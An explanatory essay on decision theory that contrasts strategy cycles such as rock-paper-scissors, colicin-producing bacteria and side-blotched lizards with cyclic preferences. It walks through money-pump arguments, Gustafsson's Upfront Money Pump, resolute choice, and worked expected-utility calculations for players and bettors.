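# Cycles among strategies and cycles in preferences: why rock-paper-scissors does not make an agent incoherent

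## What are the two kinds of cycle, and which one does a money pump exploit?

Rock-paper-scissors is a hand game in which two players each show one of three shapes at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock; matching shapes are a draw. No shape is best, because each loses to another.

The money-pump argument belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, anything that chooses) should act given what it wants and believes. The argument concerns an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences form a cycle. A trader can charge this agent a fee for each swap to something it prefers, until it holds what it started with and has lost the fees. Many philosophers and economists conclude that rational preferences never form a cycle.

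A money pump exploits a cycle in a single agent's preferences among three items. Rock-paper-scissors also has three items in a ring, but its ring shows which shape beats which, and that doesn't depend on what anybody wants. The money pump argument therefore gives no reason to think that someone who plays the game is incoherent.

### Relations, transitivity and cycles

A relation is a condition that holds, or fails to hold, between things taken in a certain order. For example, "taller than" is a relation between people. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Taller than" is transitive: if Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl.

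A cycle is a chain of links that closes on itself: A stands in the relation to B, B to C, and C to A. Three people at a round table form one, because each sits immediately to the left of another. If a relation never holds in both directions between the same two things, a cycle rules out transitivity. The links from A to B and from B to C would require a link from A to C, and the link between those two runs the other way. (A relation can also fail to be transitive without any cycle. Ann may be Beth's mother and Beth Carl's mother, but Ann is not Carl's mother, and nobody in that family is their own ancestor.)

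These terms are not specific to preferences. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) gave three conditions, including transitivity, that a rational person's ranking of alternatives should meet. They noted that mountains ordered by height, cars ordered by price and whole numbers ordered by size also meet all three. A ranking of mountains is not a set of preferences just because it has the same form, and the same is true of cycles. Whether a cycle is a fault depends on the relation that forms it, and the cycle formed by diners at a round table does not mean that anyone has made a mistake.

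### A cycle that contains no preferences

Game theorists write rock-paper-scissors as a table of payoffs. Each entry gives the result for the player who picks the row when the opponent picks the column: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The +1 entries define the relation "beats". Rock has +1 against scissors, scissors against paper, and paper against rock. In contests involving luck, "beats" means winning against a given rival more often than not, so a football team can beat another in this sense and still lose some matches to it. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three form a cycle of strategies.

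Such cycles also occur among bacteria, which have no preferences. Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make a toxin, colicin, that kills other *E. coli*. Making it slows a strain's growth, partly because a cell has to burst to release it. Other strains are sensitive to the toxin. A third group resists it, but the mutations that keep the toxin out also hinder the uptake of nutrients. The review *Spatial structure* describes a cycle among the three, in which producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outcompete producers.

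Two of the links in this cycle come from differences in growth rate, and the third comes from a toxin. In the growth measurements of *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, the sensitive strain grew fastest in all three media tested, followed by the resistant strain and then the producer. Growth alone would therefore rank the strains from first to last. The toxin turns this ranking into a cycle because it lets the slowest strain destroy the fastest.

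On a surface such as an agar plate, where cells mostly meet their neighbours, patches of the three strains keep displacing one another and no strain takes over. In a well-mixed liquid this protection fails, because any strain can use the space that the producers' toxin clears, so producers do badly while they are rare. A biologist needs the cycle to explain which strains survive, but does not need to ascribe any preferences to the bacteria, and nobody could offer a colony a swap.

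Animals that presumably do want things can form the same pattern. Sinervo and Lively (*The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, 1996) applied a game-theoretic model to the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three throat colours. Orange males overpower blue ones and hold large territories, yellow males sneak into those territories to mate, and blue males guard their females closely enough to keep yellow ones away. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, 2026) found that most yellow males share the genetic background of blue ones, and some turn blue when a territory becomes vacant. The cycle is therefore among mating strategies, and a lizard can switch strategies without changing the cycle.

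Set beside each other, the two relations differ on every point that matters for the money pump.

| | "Beats", in a cycle of strategies | "Prefers", in cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds between | Two moves, strategies or competitors that meet in a contest | Two options, for one agent at one time |
| What makes it true | The rules of the game, or the physical facts that decide the contest | The agent's own ranking of the options |
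| Does it need an agent? | No | Yes |
| What ties the three links together | Three separate contests happen to line up in a ring | One agent holds all three preferences at once |

### What it takes to have cyclic preferences

An agent strictly prefers A to B when it ranks A above B, rather than being indifferent between them. Its preferences are cyclic when it strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time. A man who picks tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over cocoa on Tuesday and cocoa over tea on Wednesday may not have cyclic preferences, because he may have stopped liking tea by Wednesday. Davidson and colleagues noted that since choices come one after another, each could come from an orderly ranking that lasted only a moment. They suggested treating a preference as a disposition that an agent has over some stretch of time. Choices are then evidence of the disposition,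 though they can mislead. If we learn that the man changed his mind halfway through the week, we no longer conclude from his choices that his preferences were cyclic.

What the agent ranks also matters. A final outcome is a description of how things end that includes everything the agent cares about. For example, if someone choosing between jobs also cares about money, "the assistant professorship, and $20 less in savings" is closer to a final outcome than "the assistant professorship" alone. Most choices could lead to any of several final outcomes, and decision theorists call a list of those outcomes with their probabilities a prospect.

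The standard account of how to rank prospects is expected utility theory. It gives every final outcome o a number u(o), its utility, and values a prospect X at the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability p(o) that X gives to the outcome:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

An agent who ranks options by expected utility (EU) likes X at least as well as Y exactly when EU(X) is at least as large as EU(Y). If she assigns utilities of 10, 7 and 4 to three jobs, a coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, so she is indifferent between the toss and the middle job. Such an agent cannot have cyclic preferences. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself.

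So anyone with cyclic preferences violates expected utility theory. Whether that also makes them irrational is an open question, which the money pump argument is meant to settle.

### The dean and his three contracts

Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* is the fullest recent defence of this style of reasoning, begins with a scene in a dean's office in 1955. A new professor has three possible contracts:

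- A: full professor, at $5,000
- B: associate professor, at $5,500
- C: assistant professor, at $6,000

She prefers A to B, because the grander title is worth more to her than $500. She prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the salary gap between them is $1,000, and that matters more to her than the title. Each judgement sounds sensible on its own.

She holds contract A. The dean offers her contract C for $20, and she pays because she prefers C to A. She then pays $20 to trade C for B, which she prefers to C, and another $20 to trade B for A, which she prefers to B. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean is ready to offer her C again.

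Before Gustafsson, Davidson and colleagues told the story of a "Mr. S." who bribes a department head over the same three posts, and they credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. They also made a simpler objection that involves no bribes. If choosing rationally means choosing something when you prefer no other available option, Mr. S. cannot do it, because whichever job he takes, he would rather have another. The money pump turns this abstract problem into a loss that the agent itself cares about.

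The pump works only if the agent strictly prefers each contract to the one it gives up and its preferences stay the same from the first swap to the last. If the professor had come to like research posts less while the dean was talking, each of her payments might have bought a real improvement.

She must also be willing to pay something at every step. Gustafsson defends this as a requirement on strict preference in general: someone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, however thin, and so should accept some small sacrifice to get it. In the story this means that $60 is too little to upset any of her comparisons. If we write "<" for "is less preferred than", her preferences look like this:

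A < C − $20 < B − $40 < A − $60

And yet A − $60 is the same contract as A with less money, and she certainly likes it less than A.

The series of trades must also bring her back to where she began. Paying $20 to exchange A for C and then stopping would be an ordinary purchase, since she got something she wanted more. She has a problem only if she ends up with what she started with and less money. Her course of action is then worse than not trading in one respect and better in none, which is roughly what decision theorists mean when they call it dominated.

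The most easily overlooked condition is that the exploiter must know no more than the agent does. Rabinowicz (2014) insists on this in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. Even a fully rational person can lose money to someone better informed, such as a used-car seller who knows that the gearbox is faulty. The buyer loses money because they lack information, so the loss is no evidence that their preferences are incoherent. Rabinowicz points out, in discussing bets, that an exploiter who builds a scheme around the agent's attitudes must know those attitudes, so the agent must know them too. The same applies to a dean who builds a scheme around the agent's preferences.

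A money pump in the strict sense is a series of offers through which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. The scene in the office doesn't meet this standard, because the dean makes his offers one at a time, and the professor doesn't know when she pays for C that offers of B and A will follow. To test her by this standard, we have to tell her about all the offers before the first one and see whether she still pays.

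### How foresight stops the pump

In the office the professor chose myopically, judging each offer as if it were the last she would get. Once she knows the whole series of offers, she can do better by working out what she would do at the end and reasoning back to the present. Decision theorists call this backward induction.

In Gustafsson's slightly simplified version, only the last swap costs money. The dean announces that he will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B at a price of $20. If she refuses an offer, the series stops and she keeps what she has.

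She starts with the final offer. If she held B, she would pay $20 to trade it for A, because she prefers the full professorship to the associate one by more than $20. At the offer before that, she would hold C and could see that accepting B would lead her to pay for A. Her choice would therefore be between C and A − $20, and she would refuse because she prefers C. So when the dean first offers to swap A for C, she knows that if she takes C she will keep it. She prefers C to A, so she accepts, and the dean earns nothing.

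The result is much the same when every swap carries a fee. Rabinowicz finds that the agent pays for one exchange and then stops. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes a cruder form of the foresight reply, in which the agent foresees the trap and refuses to trade at all. On either account, the agent keeps her cyclic preferences and is not pumped.

Making a plan helps less if the agent doesn't check whether she will keep to it. A chooser whom Gustafsson calls "naive" may plan to end up with B, which is as defensible a goal as any other option in the cycle, and accept two swaps to get it. When she is then offered A for $20, she abandons the plan and accepts.

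However, a persistent exploiter can still exploit an agent with foresight, as Rabinowicz himself proposed. There are three rounds, and if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round, so she can no longer keep A by refusing at the start. An agent who reasons backwards therefore accepts in every round and ends up where she started, minus the fees.

The weak spot in this reasoning is that, to decide about the opening offer, she must predict what she would do later if she refused it. By the same reasoning, refusing would be a mistake, and it is not obvious that someone who has just made one mistake should trust herself to make no more. Rabinowicz had thought that this problem arose only in the final round, where predictions about later choices no longer matter. Dougherty noticed that it also arises in the middle round. Gustafsson shows that if the agent expects even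 a few blunders after a blunder, refusing the opening offer can become the right choice.

Dougherty proposed a way round that does not use backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. A vendor offers her strawberry for vanilla and a fee, chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate, and each offer stands whatever she has done about the others. Each trade improves her collection by her own standards, whatever she does about the other two. If she makes all three, she has one pint of each flavour, as before, and less money. The argument is neat but, as Dougherty admits, it works only if Jones's taste in single pints does not depend on what else she owns, and only if accepting one offer does not cause her to accept or refuse another. The dean cannot use it, since a professor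 cannot hold one post of each rank and trade them separately.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson's preferred answer to foresight is the Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean asks for the money at the beginning. The professor again holds contract A and knows the full schedule. The dean will make up to three offers, one at a time, and will stop as soon as she accepts one.

1. She pays $20 and keeps contract A.
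2. She exchanges A for B, free of charge.
3. She exchanges A for C, free of charge.

If she says no three times, she keeps A and pays nothing. As before, she works from the end.

| Offer | What she is really choosing between | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 3: exchange A for C | C, or A if she refuses | Takes C, which she prefers to A |
| 2: exchange A for B | B, or C if she refuses, since she would then take offer 3 | Takes B, which she prefers to C |
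| 1: pay $20 and keep A | A − $20, or B if she refuses, since she would then take offer 2 | Pays, because she prefers A − $20 to B |

So she pays $20 for a contract she already had. She has overlooked nothing, and the dean has no information that she lacks. She pays because she looks ahead and sees that if she keeps her money now, she will soon trade the full professorship for a post she likes less.

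She pays because her preferences form a ring, not because the offers come in an odd order. If her preferences among the three posts formed an ordinary ranking, refusing the fee would lead, by the same backward reasoning, to whichever post she ranked highest. She would consider that post at least as good as A, and therefore better than A − $20, so she would refuse to pay.

The set-up also avoids the worry about trusting oneself after a mistake. In Rabinowicz's scheme, the recommended path continued through further choices. Here the recommended choice is to pay at once, and no choices follow it. Gustafsson can therefore rely on the much weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at points she can reach without having chosen irrationally.

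His proof is by contradiction. Suppose she could reach all three offers without an irrational choice. Then she would be rational at offer 3 and take C. Knowing this at offer 2, she would be irrational to refuse B. But she can only reach offer 3 by refusing B, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that she could reach offers 1 and 2 without an irrational choice. Refusing B must then be irrational, so she would take it. Knowing this at offer 1, she would be choosing between A − $20 and B, and it would be irrational to refuse to pay. But she can only reach offer 2 by refusing to pay, so this supposition fails too. Her only rational choice is therefore to pay at the start.

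The scheme works for a preference cycle of any length. The exploiter begins with the same fee and then offers each of the remaining items in turn. If adding a penny to each option would not change the agent's preferences, the exploiter can use a longer tree of the same design to take more than $1,000,000 from her.

Gustafsson agrees that it was reasonable for the professor to pay, *given what she wanted*. When she paid, she could not secure the full professorship for free, because she could not make her later self turn down B and C. But he is criticizing her preferences. The only reason she could not count on her later self is that those preferences form a cycle, so it is hard to see how defending her decision to pay makes them look any better.

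Another suggestion is that she should regulate herself by avoiding any option that may lead to a result she would never have picked from the full list. She would never pick A − $20 when plain A is on the same list, so under this rule she should refuse the fee. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to her. He also builds a more elaborate pump from lotteries over the three options, in which both of her opening moves lead to results she is supposed to avoid, so the rule gives her no guidance and she pays.

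Another escape is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "A, having paid for it needlessly" counts as a different outcome from "A − $20". How much redescription to allow is a large, separate question.

Gustafsson assumes that whether someone's preferences are rational cannot depend on which situations she happens to meet. One possible situation in which they force her to pay money for nothing is therefore enough for the argument, however few crooked deans there are. He does not claim that cyclic preferences tend to cost people money in practice.

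### Resolute choice

The one serious way left to avoid the pump is resolute choice. Under backward induction, only the options still open matter at each choice. A resolute agent instead adopts a plan and carries it out, even where she would have chosen differently without the plan. In the Upfront Money Pump, she resolves to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps contract A and her $20.

Edward McClennen developed this idea, and Rabinowicz treats something close to it as central to the subject. On his view, money pumps work only on agents who make their decisions one at a time. An agent who decides about the whole series at once can't be exploited, provided she can do the arithmetic and prefers to be better off, because she will see that refusing every offer leaves her better off than paying. But people often have to decide one choice at a time, since it is hard to foresee all their future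 choices and even harder to commit to them in advance. Rabinowicz therefore reads the argument as conditional advice that people who decide this way should not have cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson grants less than this. He distinguishes six accounts of what being resolute might involve and finds each inadequate. If the professor sticks to her plan while still preferring C to A, then at offer 3 she acts against her own preference, all things considered. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she now likes A best, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. If the plan removes her ability to accept the later offers, she is no longer in the situation described, where she could accept them. And if she cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, or about not being pumped, Gustafsson thinks she is giving weight to something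 that no longer gives her a reason, like a person who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

This last reply is the most open to dispute because it relies on a view about what a rational person may care about, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Many people care about keeping their resolutions and don't feel foolish for it. His point about acting against one's preference is harder to answer. At offer 3, the dean offers the resolute professor, at no charge, a contract she prefers to her own, and she has to refuse it.

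## Does a rock-paper-scissors player have cyclic preferences?

The professor in the dean's office ranked the contracts themselves, but someone playing rock-paper-scissors usually doesn't care about the shapes. She prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, so her ranking of the outcomes contains no cycle. It can still seem that her ranking of the shapes must be cyclic, because she has to choose one and each loses to another.

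Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988) that a chess player also prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, but chooses among legal moves, and may need a good deal of analysis to find out which move is best for him. They question whether we can infer that he has preferences among moves just because he chooses among them. If he does, they come from his preferences about results and his expectations about what each move will lead to. Likewise, a rock-paper-scissors player can't rank the moves until she has some belief about what her opponent will do.

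### Ranking the moves

Suppose a win is worth 1 to her, a draw 0 and a loss −1. She thinks her opponent will throw rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s, and these add up to 1. Rock wins if the opponent throws scissors and loses if the opponent throws paper, so its expected utility is s − p. The other two follow in the same way:

EU(rock) = s − p

EU(paper) = r − s

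EU(scissors) = p − r

If she expects rock 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, her options look like this:

| Her move | Chance of a win | Chance of a draw | Chance of a loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

She prefers paper to rock and rock to scissors. She also prefers paper to scissors, even though scissors beats paper, because her opponent probably won't throw paper.

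If she thinks her opponent is equally likely to make any of the three moves, each of her own moves has an expected utility of zero. She is then indifferent among them, so her preferences don't form a cycle. She would happily let someone else pick for her, and she wouldn't pay to swap one move for another.

No other belief gives her a cycle either. To see why, subtract the value of rock from the value of paper:

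EU(paper) − EU(rock) = (r − s) − (s − p) = r + p − 2s = 1 − 3s

The last step uses r + p = 1 − s. So she prefers paper to rock exactly when she thinks the chance of scissors is below one third. By the same arithmetic, she prefers rock to scissors exactly when p is below one third, and scissors to paper exactly when r is below one third. To hold all three preferences at once, she would have to give each throw a probability below one third. The probabilities would then add up to less than 1, which is impossible because the opponent has to throw something. A cycle in the other direction would need all three probabilities to be above one third, and they would then add up to more than 1.

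The exact utilities don't matter. If she thought a draw nearly as good as a win, or took special pleasure in winning with rock, the formulas would change. Each move would still have a single expected utility, so her preferences among the moves couldn't form a cycle.

Her ranking changes when her belief does. If she is sure that her opponent will throw rock, she throws paper. If she then learns that this opponent always follows rock with paper, she throws scissors in the next round, and she may throw rock in the round after that. Someone who wrote down only her throws might think her preferences were cyclic, but in each round she had a complete ranking without a cycle, and she wanted to win throughout. The same is true when she second-guesses herself. She expects rock and plans paper, then thinks the opponent will foresee paper and throw scissors, so she plans rock, and so on. Each step replaces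 one prediction with another. She may never settle on a prediction, and an opponent who predicts her better than she predicts them will tend to win, but neither problem gives her cyclic preferences.

### Games with only two moves

A better objection doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. Suppose the rules allow both players only paper and rock. Against rock, paper wins and rock draws, while against paper, paper draws and rock loses. Paper does better whatever the opponent throws, so a player can prefer it without predicting the opponent's throw. For the same reason, she should throw rock if the rules allow only rock and scissors, and scissors if they allow only scissors and paper. She can hold all three preferences at the same time, and together they look like a cycle.

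This objection came up on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, in the comments under jimrandomh's post *Value Stability and Aggregation* (2011). The commenter endoself had asked for three things over which preferences are not transitive, and jacob_cannell offered paper, rock and scissors. Another commenter, Sniffnoy, replied that although paper beats rock, this is no reason to prefer paper. jacob_cannell then turned to "subset games", in which each player only ever has two options.

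In reply, endoself gave the 40/30/30 example worked out above and said that paper isn't necessarily a better choice than rock, since "it would just beat rock in a game". Endoself called treating the winning move as the better choice a "level confusion". This is correct about the full game but doesn't deal with the subset games, because when only paper and rock are allowed, paper is the better choice as well as the winning one. Sniffnoy's second reply comes closer to dealing with them. Someone who can throw only paper or rock is playing "a different game entirely", and a preference for paper in that game doesn't carry over to the game with three moves.

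The formula for paper and rock supports Sniffnoy. If the rules forbid scissors, then s is zero and the difference 1 − 3s is 1, which is paper's one-step advantage in the two-move game. Forbidding paper makes p zero, and forbidding rock makes r zero. Each set of rules makes the player certain of a different fact about her opponent, and no opponent could make all three facts true at once. In the subset games, too, the player's ranking changes with her belief, except that here the rules change the belief.

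Hardly anybody plays such games, because two sensible players would both choose paper every time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that when one option gives a player a built-in advantage, people usually restore the balance by drawing lots or taking turns, as they do for the white pieces in chess. Rock-paper-scissors restores it by adding a third move and requiring both players to choose without knowing the other's choice.

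### Choices that run in a circle

Bar-Hillel and Margalit also describe a contest in which a rational player's choices do run in a circle. It uses three rows of numbers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An organiser offers two of the rows. The first player takes one and the second player gets the other. They draw a column at random, and whoever has the higher number in that column wins a fixed prize. B has a higher number than A in columns 1 and 3, so B beats A two times out of three. C beats B, and A beats C, just as often. The first player should therefore take B when offered A and B, C when offered B and C, and A when offered A and C.

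An observer who saw only the offers and the choices would record an intransitive pattern. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider the choices perfectly justified. Each time, the player takes a two-thirds chance of the prize over a one-third chance, and that preference is not cyclic.

The player chose from a different pair each time, but Bar-Hillel and Margalit don't accept that this leaves no pattern to explain, since any test of transitivity that offers options two at a time involves different pairs. They quote a definition from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), a standard text on game theory, which says that preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A in the paired comparison of A and B, and prefers B in the paired comparison of B and C, also prefers A in the paired comparison of A and C. If each choice of a row counts as a preference for that row, the player fails this test.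 The professor would fail it too, and if a change of pair excused the player, it would also excuse the professor, so "a different game entirely" can't be the whole answer.

The two cases differ in what happens to the rejected option. A contract the professor turns down stays on the dean's desk and makes no difference to the job she accepted, but a row the player turns down goes to her opponent, and she has to beat it. Row B gives her a two-thirds chance of the prize if she rejects A but only a one-third chance if she rejects C, so its value to her depends on which row she rejects. Bar-Hillel and Margalit similarly argue that calling one runner in a race a better bet than another is meaningless until we add "under what circumstances?"

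Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that choices can be intransitive even when the preferences behind them are transitive. This goes against the revealed-preference approach, associated with Paul Samuelson, in which economists infer people's preferences from their choices. In one of their examples, Jane goes to see a film at the Park cinema when she could have gone to the Lane. We can't tell from her choice alone whether she preferred the film, the building or the starting time, or whether she mixed up the two programmes. Bar-Hillel and Margalit admit that their own claim that preferences stay transitive is hard to prove, because they have no method for finding out what someone prefers independently of what she chooses. In the contest with the rows, though, we don't have to guess at the player's motives, since the rules specify what she can win and she would obviously rather win it.

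The psychologist Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, questions whether the transitivity axiom holds universally. He suggests that separating preferences from choices could be a "lifebuoy" for the axiom, but notes that people who insist on transitive options don't accept this defence. In his view, some options are objectively intransitive, and the mistake is to choose among them as though they formed a ranking. He quotes Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who state transitivity as a condition on preferences among choice options, as an example of a statement that doesn't separate preferences from choices. He also quotes an interview in which Stanovich, West and Toplak say that the content of the options doesn't matter to the axiom. Taken literally, these statements would make the player irrational for picking the row that is likelier to win. Some economists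 do call this sort of pattern a cycle of preferences. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2016) describes a "preference (and choice) cycle" in the decisions of someone who does best by picking whichever of two portfolios is likelier to come out ahead.

Poddiakov would pick the same rows as Bar-Hillel and Margalit, and all three call such picks intransitive choices. The economists also call them preferences. Poddiakov fairly criticizes people who state the axiom for bare labels, such as "row B", and forget that a label can stand for different prospects on different occasions. But the word we use for the picks doesn't affect the money-pump argument, which concerns an agent's ranking of what it ends up with. If we call the picks preferences, we have to say that preferences in this sense may be cyclic without the person being at fault. The professor's preferences are still open to criticism,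 because each of her contracts stays the same whatever she turns down.

### Does a finer description make transitivity empty?

The defence of the player depends on describing her options more fully. "Paper against rock", which wins, is a different option from "paper against scissors", which loses. In the contest with the rows, she has six options, since she can hold any of the three rows against either of the other two. Three give her a two-thirds chance of the prize, and three give her a one-third chance. None of the six occurs in more than one of her choices, so her preferences among them can't form a cycle.

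A commenter on jimrandomh's post tried to avoid this sort of reply with a story about a god that receives ravens, obsidian blades or human flesh as sacrifices. The god has three aspects, and its taste depends on which aspect is present. endoself answered that the god prefers a raven to obsidian *in one of its aspects* but not in general, and that a preference has to take all relevant factors into account.

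But this depends on which differences count as relevant. The professor could say that an associate professorship accepted in place of a full one is a different option from one accepted in place of an assistant professorship. She too would then have six options, each occurring only once, and no cycle. Anyone could do the same with any set of choices, and the ban on cyclic preferences would then rule out nothing, as Gustafsson recognises in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

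His solution, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Rationality doesn't require indifference between winning and losing, so a win with paper and a loss with paper count as different outcomes. The two descriptions of the associate professorship refer to the same title and salary. If the professor has no good reason to care which other contract she turned down, both descriptions refer to one outcome, and her preferences form a cycle again.

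The principle leads to a similar conclusion about jacob_cannell's second example, in which someone offered activities in pairs picks fishing over dancing, dancing over reading, and reading over fishing. endoself said they would try to correct their own brain if it worked like this. That seems right as long as an afternoon of reading is the same outcome whether the alternative was fishing or dancing.

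Sometimes the alternative does matter. In a case that Gustafsson discusses, a person prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home seems cowardly to her when the alternative is mountaineering. "Home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are then different outcomes, and her preferences form an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

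Suppose she also prefers mountaineering to "home instead of Rome". This completes a cycle, but it seems that nobody could exploit it. An exploiter would have to offer her a choice between mountaineering and staying at home with Rome as the only alternative, which is impossible because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. Gustafsson replies that she may reasonably care about being a coward but not about the list of alternatives as such. His principle, which can merge outcomes as well as separate them, therefore treats "home instead of Rome" as the same outcome as "home, without being a coward". Someone could offer her that outcome alongside mountaineering, perhaps on a day when nobody would think it cowardly to stay in, and the money pump would work again.

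The principle can't be applied without a view on what a rational person may care about. A person prone to regret, for example, will deny that she must be indifferent between seeing a mediocre film when nothing better was showing and seeing it after passing up a better one. If regret is a reasonable thing to care about, these are two different outcomes, and some apparent cycles in her preferences will disappear. Otherwise they are the same outcome, and the cycles remain. Gustafsson makes the same kind of judgement when he rejects the professor's plea that she minds having paid needlessly, and a purely formal theory of choice can't supply that judgement. A defender of cyclic preferences can accept his principle and still dispute how he applies it.

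The principle can also run into a contradiction when differences are too small to notice. Suppose three cups of coffee contain one, two and three lumps of sugar, and you can taste the difference between the first and the third but not between either of them and the second. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, the principle makes the first cup identical to the second and the second identical to the third, but not the first to the third. This is impossible because identity is transitive. Gustafsson avoids the contradiction by allowing indirect differences. The first cup tastes different from the third and the second doesn't, and this counts as a noticeable difference between the first two. But this distinguishes two cups by how each compares with a third, which lets other options back into the description of an outcome.

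Whether a rock-paper-scissors player has cyclic preferences doesn't depend on how these disputes turn out. Everyone agrees that a person may prefer winning to losing, and the player had this preference before anyone claimed that her preferences were cyclic.

People easily slip from "beats" to "prefers". For example, an older version of Wikipedia's *Nontransitive game* defined such a game as one whose strategies produce "one or more 'loops' of preferences", and gave rock-paper-scissors as the typical example. It described one strategy as "preferred over" another without mentioning who preferred it or what that person expected the opponent to do. Editors have since reworded the definition to refer to contests between pairs of strategies and to use the word "beats".

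## Can a bettor be pumped for money when the winners form a cycle?

The professor in the dean's office paid for C over A, then B over C, then A over B. A sports bettor can make payments that look the same. Suppose team B always beats team A, team C always beats B, and team A always beats C. A bookmaker offers her the three matches in turn. For each match, she picks a team, gains $1 if it wins and loses $1 if it doesn't, and the bookmaker charges her a fee f, which is less than $1, to place the bet. She pays to back B over A, C over B and A over C, and would happily make the same bets again.

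The bettor also makes money. Each match brings her $1 and costs her f, so after three matches she is ahead by 3(1 − f), or $2.40 if the fee is 20 cents. The professor, if she paid the same fee for each swap, would be down by 3f, or 60 cents, and would have the contract she began with. The bettor comes out ahead because each bet pays out before she buys the next, whereas the professor gets nothing from holding contract C for the few minutes before she trades it away.

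The bettor could lose money overall without being pumped. Suppose the bookmaker signs her up for the losing team in every match and charges $1.50 to change sides. Changing sides turns a loss of $1 into a gain of $1, which is worth $2 to her, so she pays. After three matches she has lost $1.50, but she would have lost $3 if she had refused to pay, so her payments bought something she couldn't have had for free.

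Real teams don't win every time, but the favourites can still form a cycle. Quanta Magazine (2024) explains this by match-ups, using three imaginary teams that each consist of a few numbers. B is the favourite against C, but C has two medium-high numbers that do better against A than any of B's. If a favourite wins with probability q, a $1 bet on it at even odds gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars on average. When q is two thirds, the average gain is 33 cents, so the bettor will pay any smaller fee for the bet.

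A bookmaker who knows each team's chances will charge about 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the favourite wins and 33 cents for a ticket on the other team, instead of offering even money. At those prices no bet gains anything on average, so the bettor won't pay a fee to place one. The cycle among the teams hasn't changed, so her earlier profit must have come from the bookmaker's generous odds.

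### Swapping one bet for another

The dean offered swaps, so a closer imitation would let the bettor exchange one bet for another before any race. Bar-Hillel and Margalit try this with an example adapted from Blyth, in which runner A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.60, and C beats A with probability 0.65. The bettor has backed A in a race against B. Someone offers, for a small fee, to move her bet to C, since C usually beats A. She declines because C isn't in the race.

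The exploiter can tempt her only by changing the race as well as the bet. If he replaces B with C and lets her back C against A, her chance of winning rises from 0.55 to 0.65. If the prize is $100 and she values each dollar equally, the change is worth $10 to her, and she will pay any amount under $10 for it.

The exploiter would now like to sell her the next step round the ring, a bet on B against C. But that bet wins only 60% of the time and she already has one that wins 65% of the time, so she refuses. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that she will pay no further, since none of the possible races gives her a better chance. There are six bets she could hold, and she ranks them without a cycle:

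| Bet | Chance of winning | Value with a $100 prize |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 0.65 | $65 |
| B against C | 0.60 | $60 |
| A against B | 0.55 | $55 |
| B against A | 0.45 | $45 |
| C against B | 0.40 | $40 |
| A against C | 0.35 | $35 |

The last column limits what anyone can charge her. Write v(x) for the value of bet x. She will pay at most v(y) − v(x) to exchange x for y. If a series of swaps takes her from x to y, then to z, and back to x, the most she will pay in total is

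[v(y) − v(x)] + [v(z) − v(y)] + [v(x) − v(z)] = 0

Every value is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel, however long the series is. An exploiter who starts her on the worst bet can charge her at most $30 in total to reach the best one, no matter how many steps he adds, and then he can sell her nothing more. The professor was willing to pay $20 at each of three steps that brought her back to the start. Those payments add up to $60, not zero, so no list of values could produce them.

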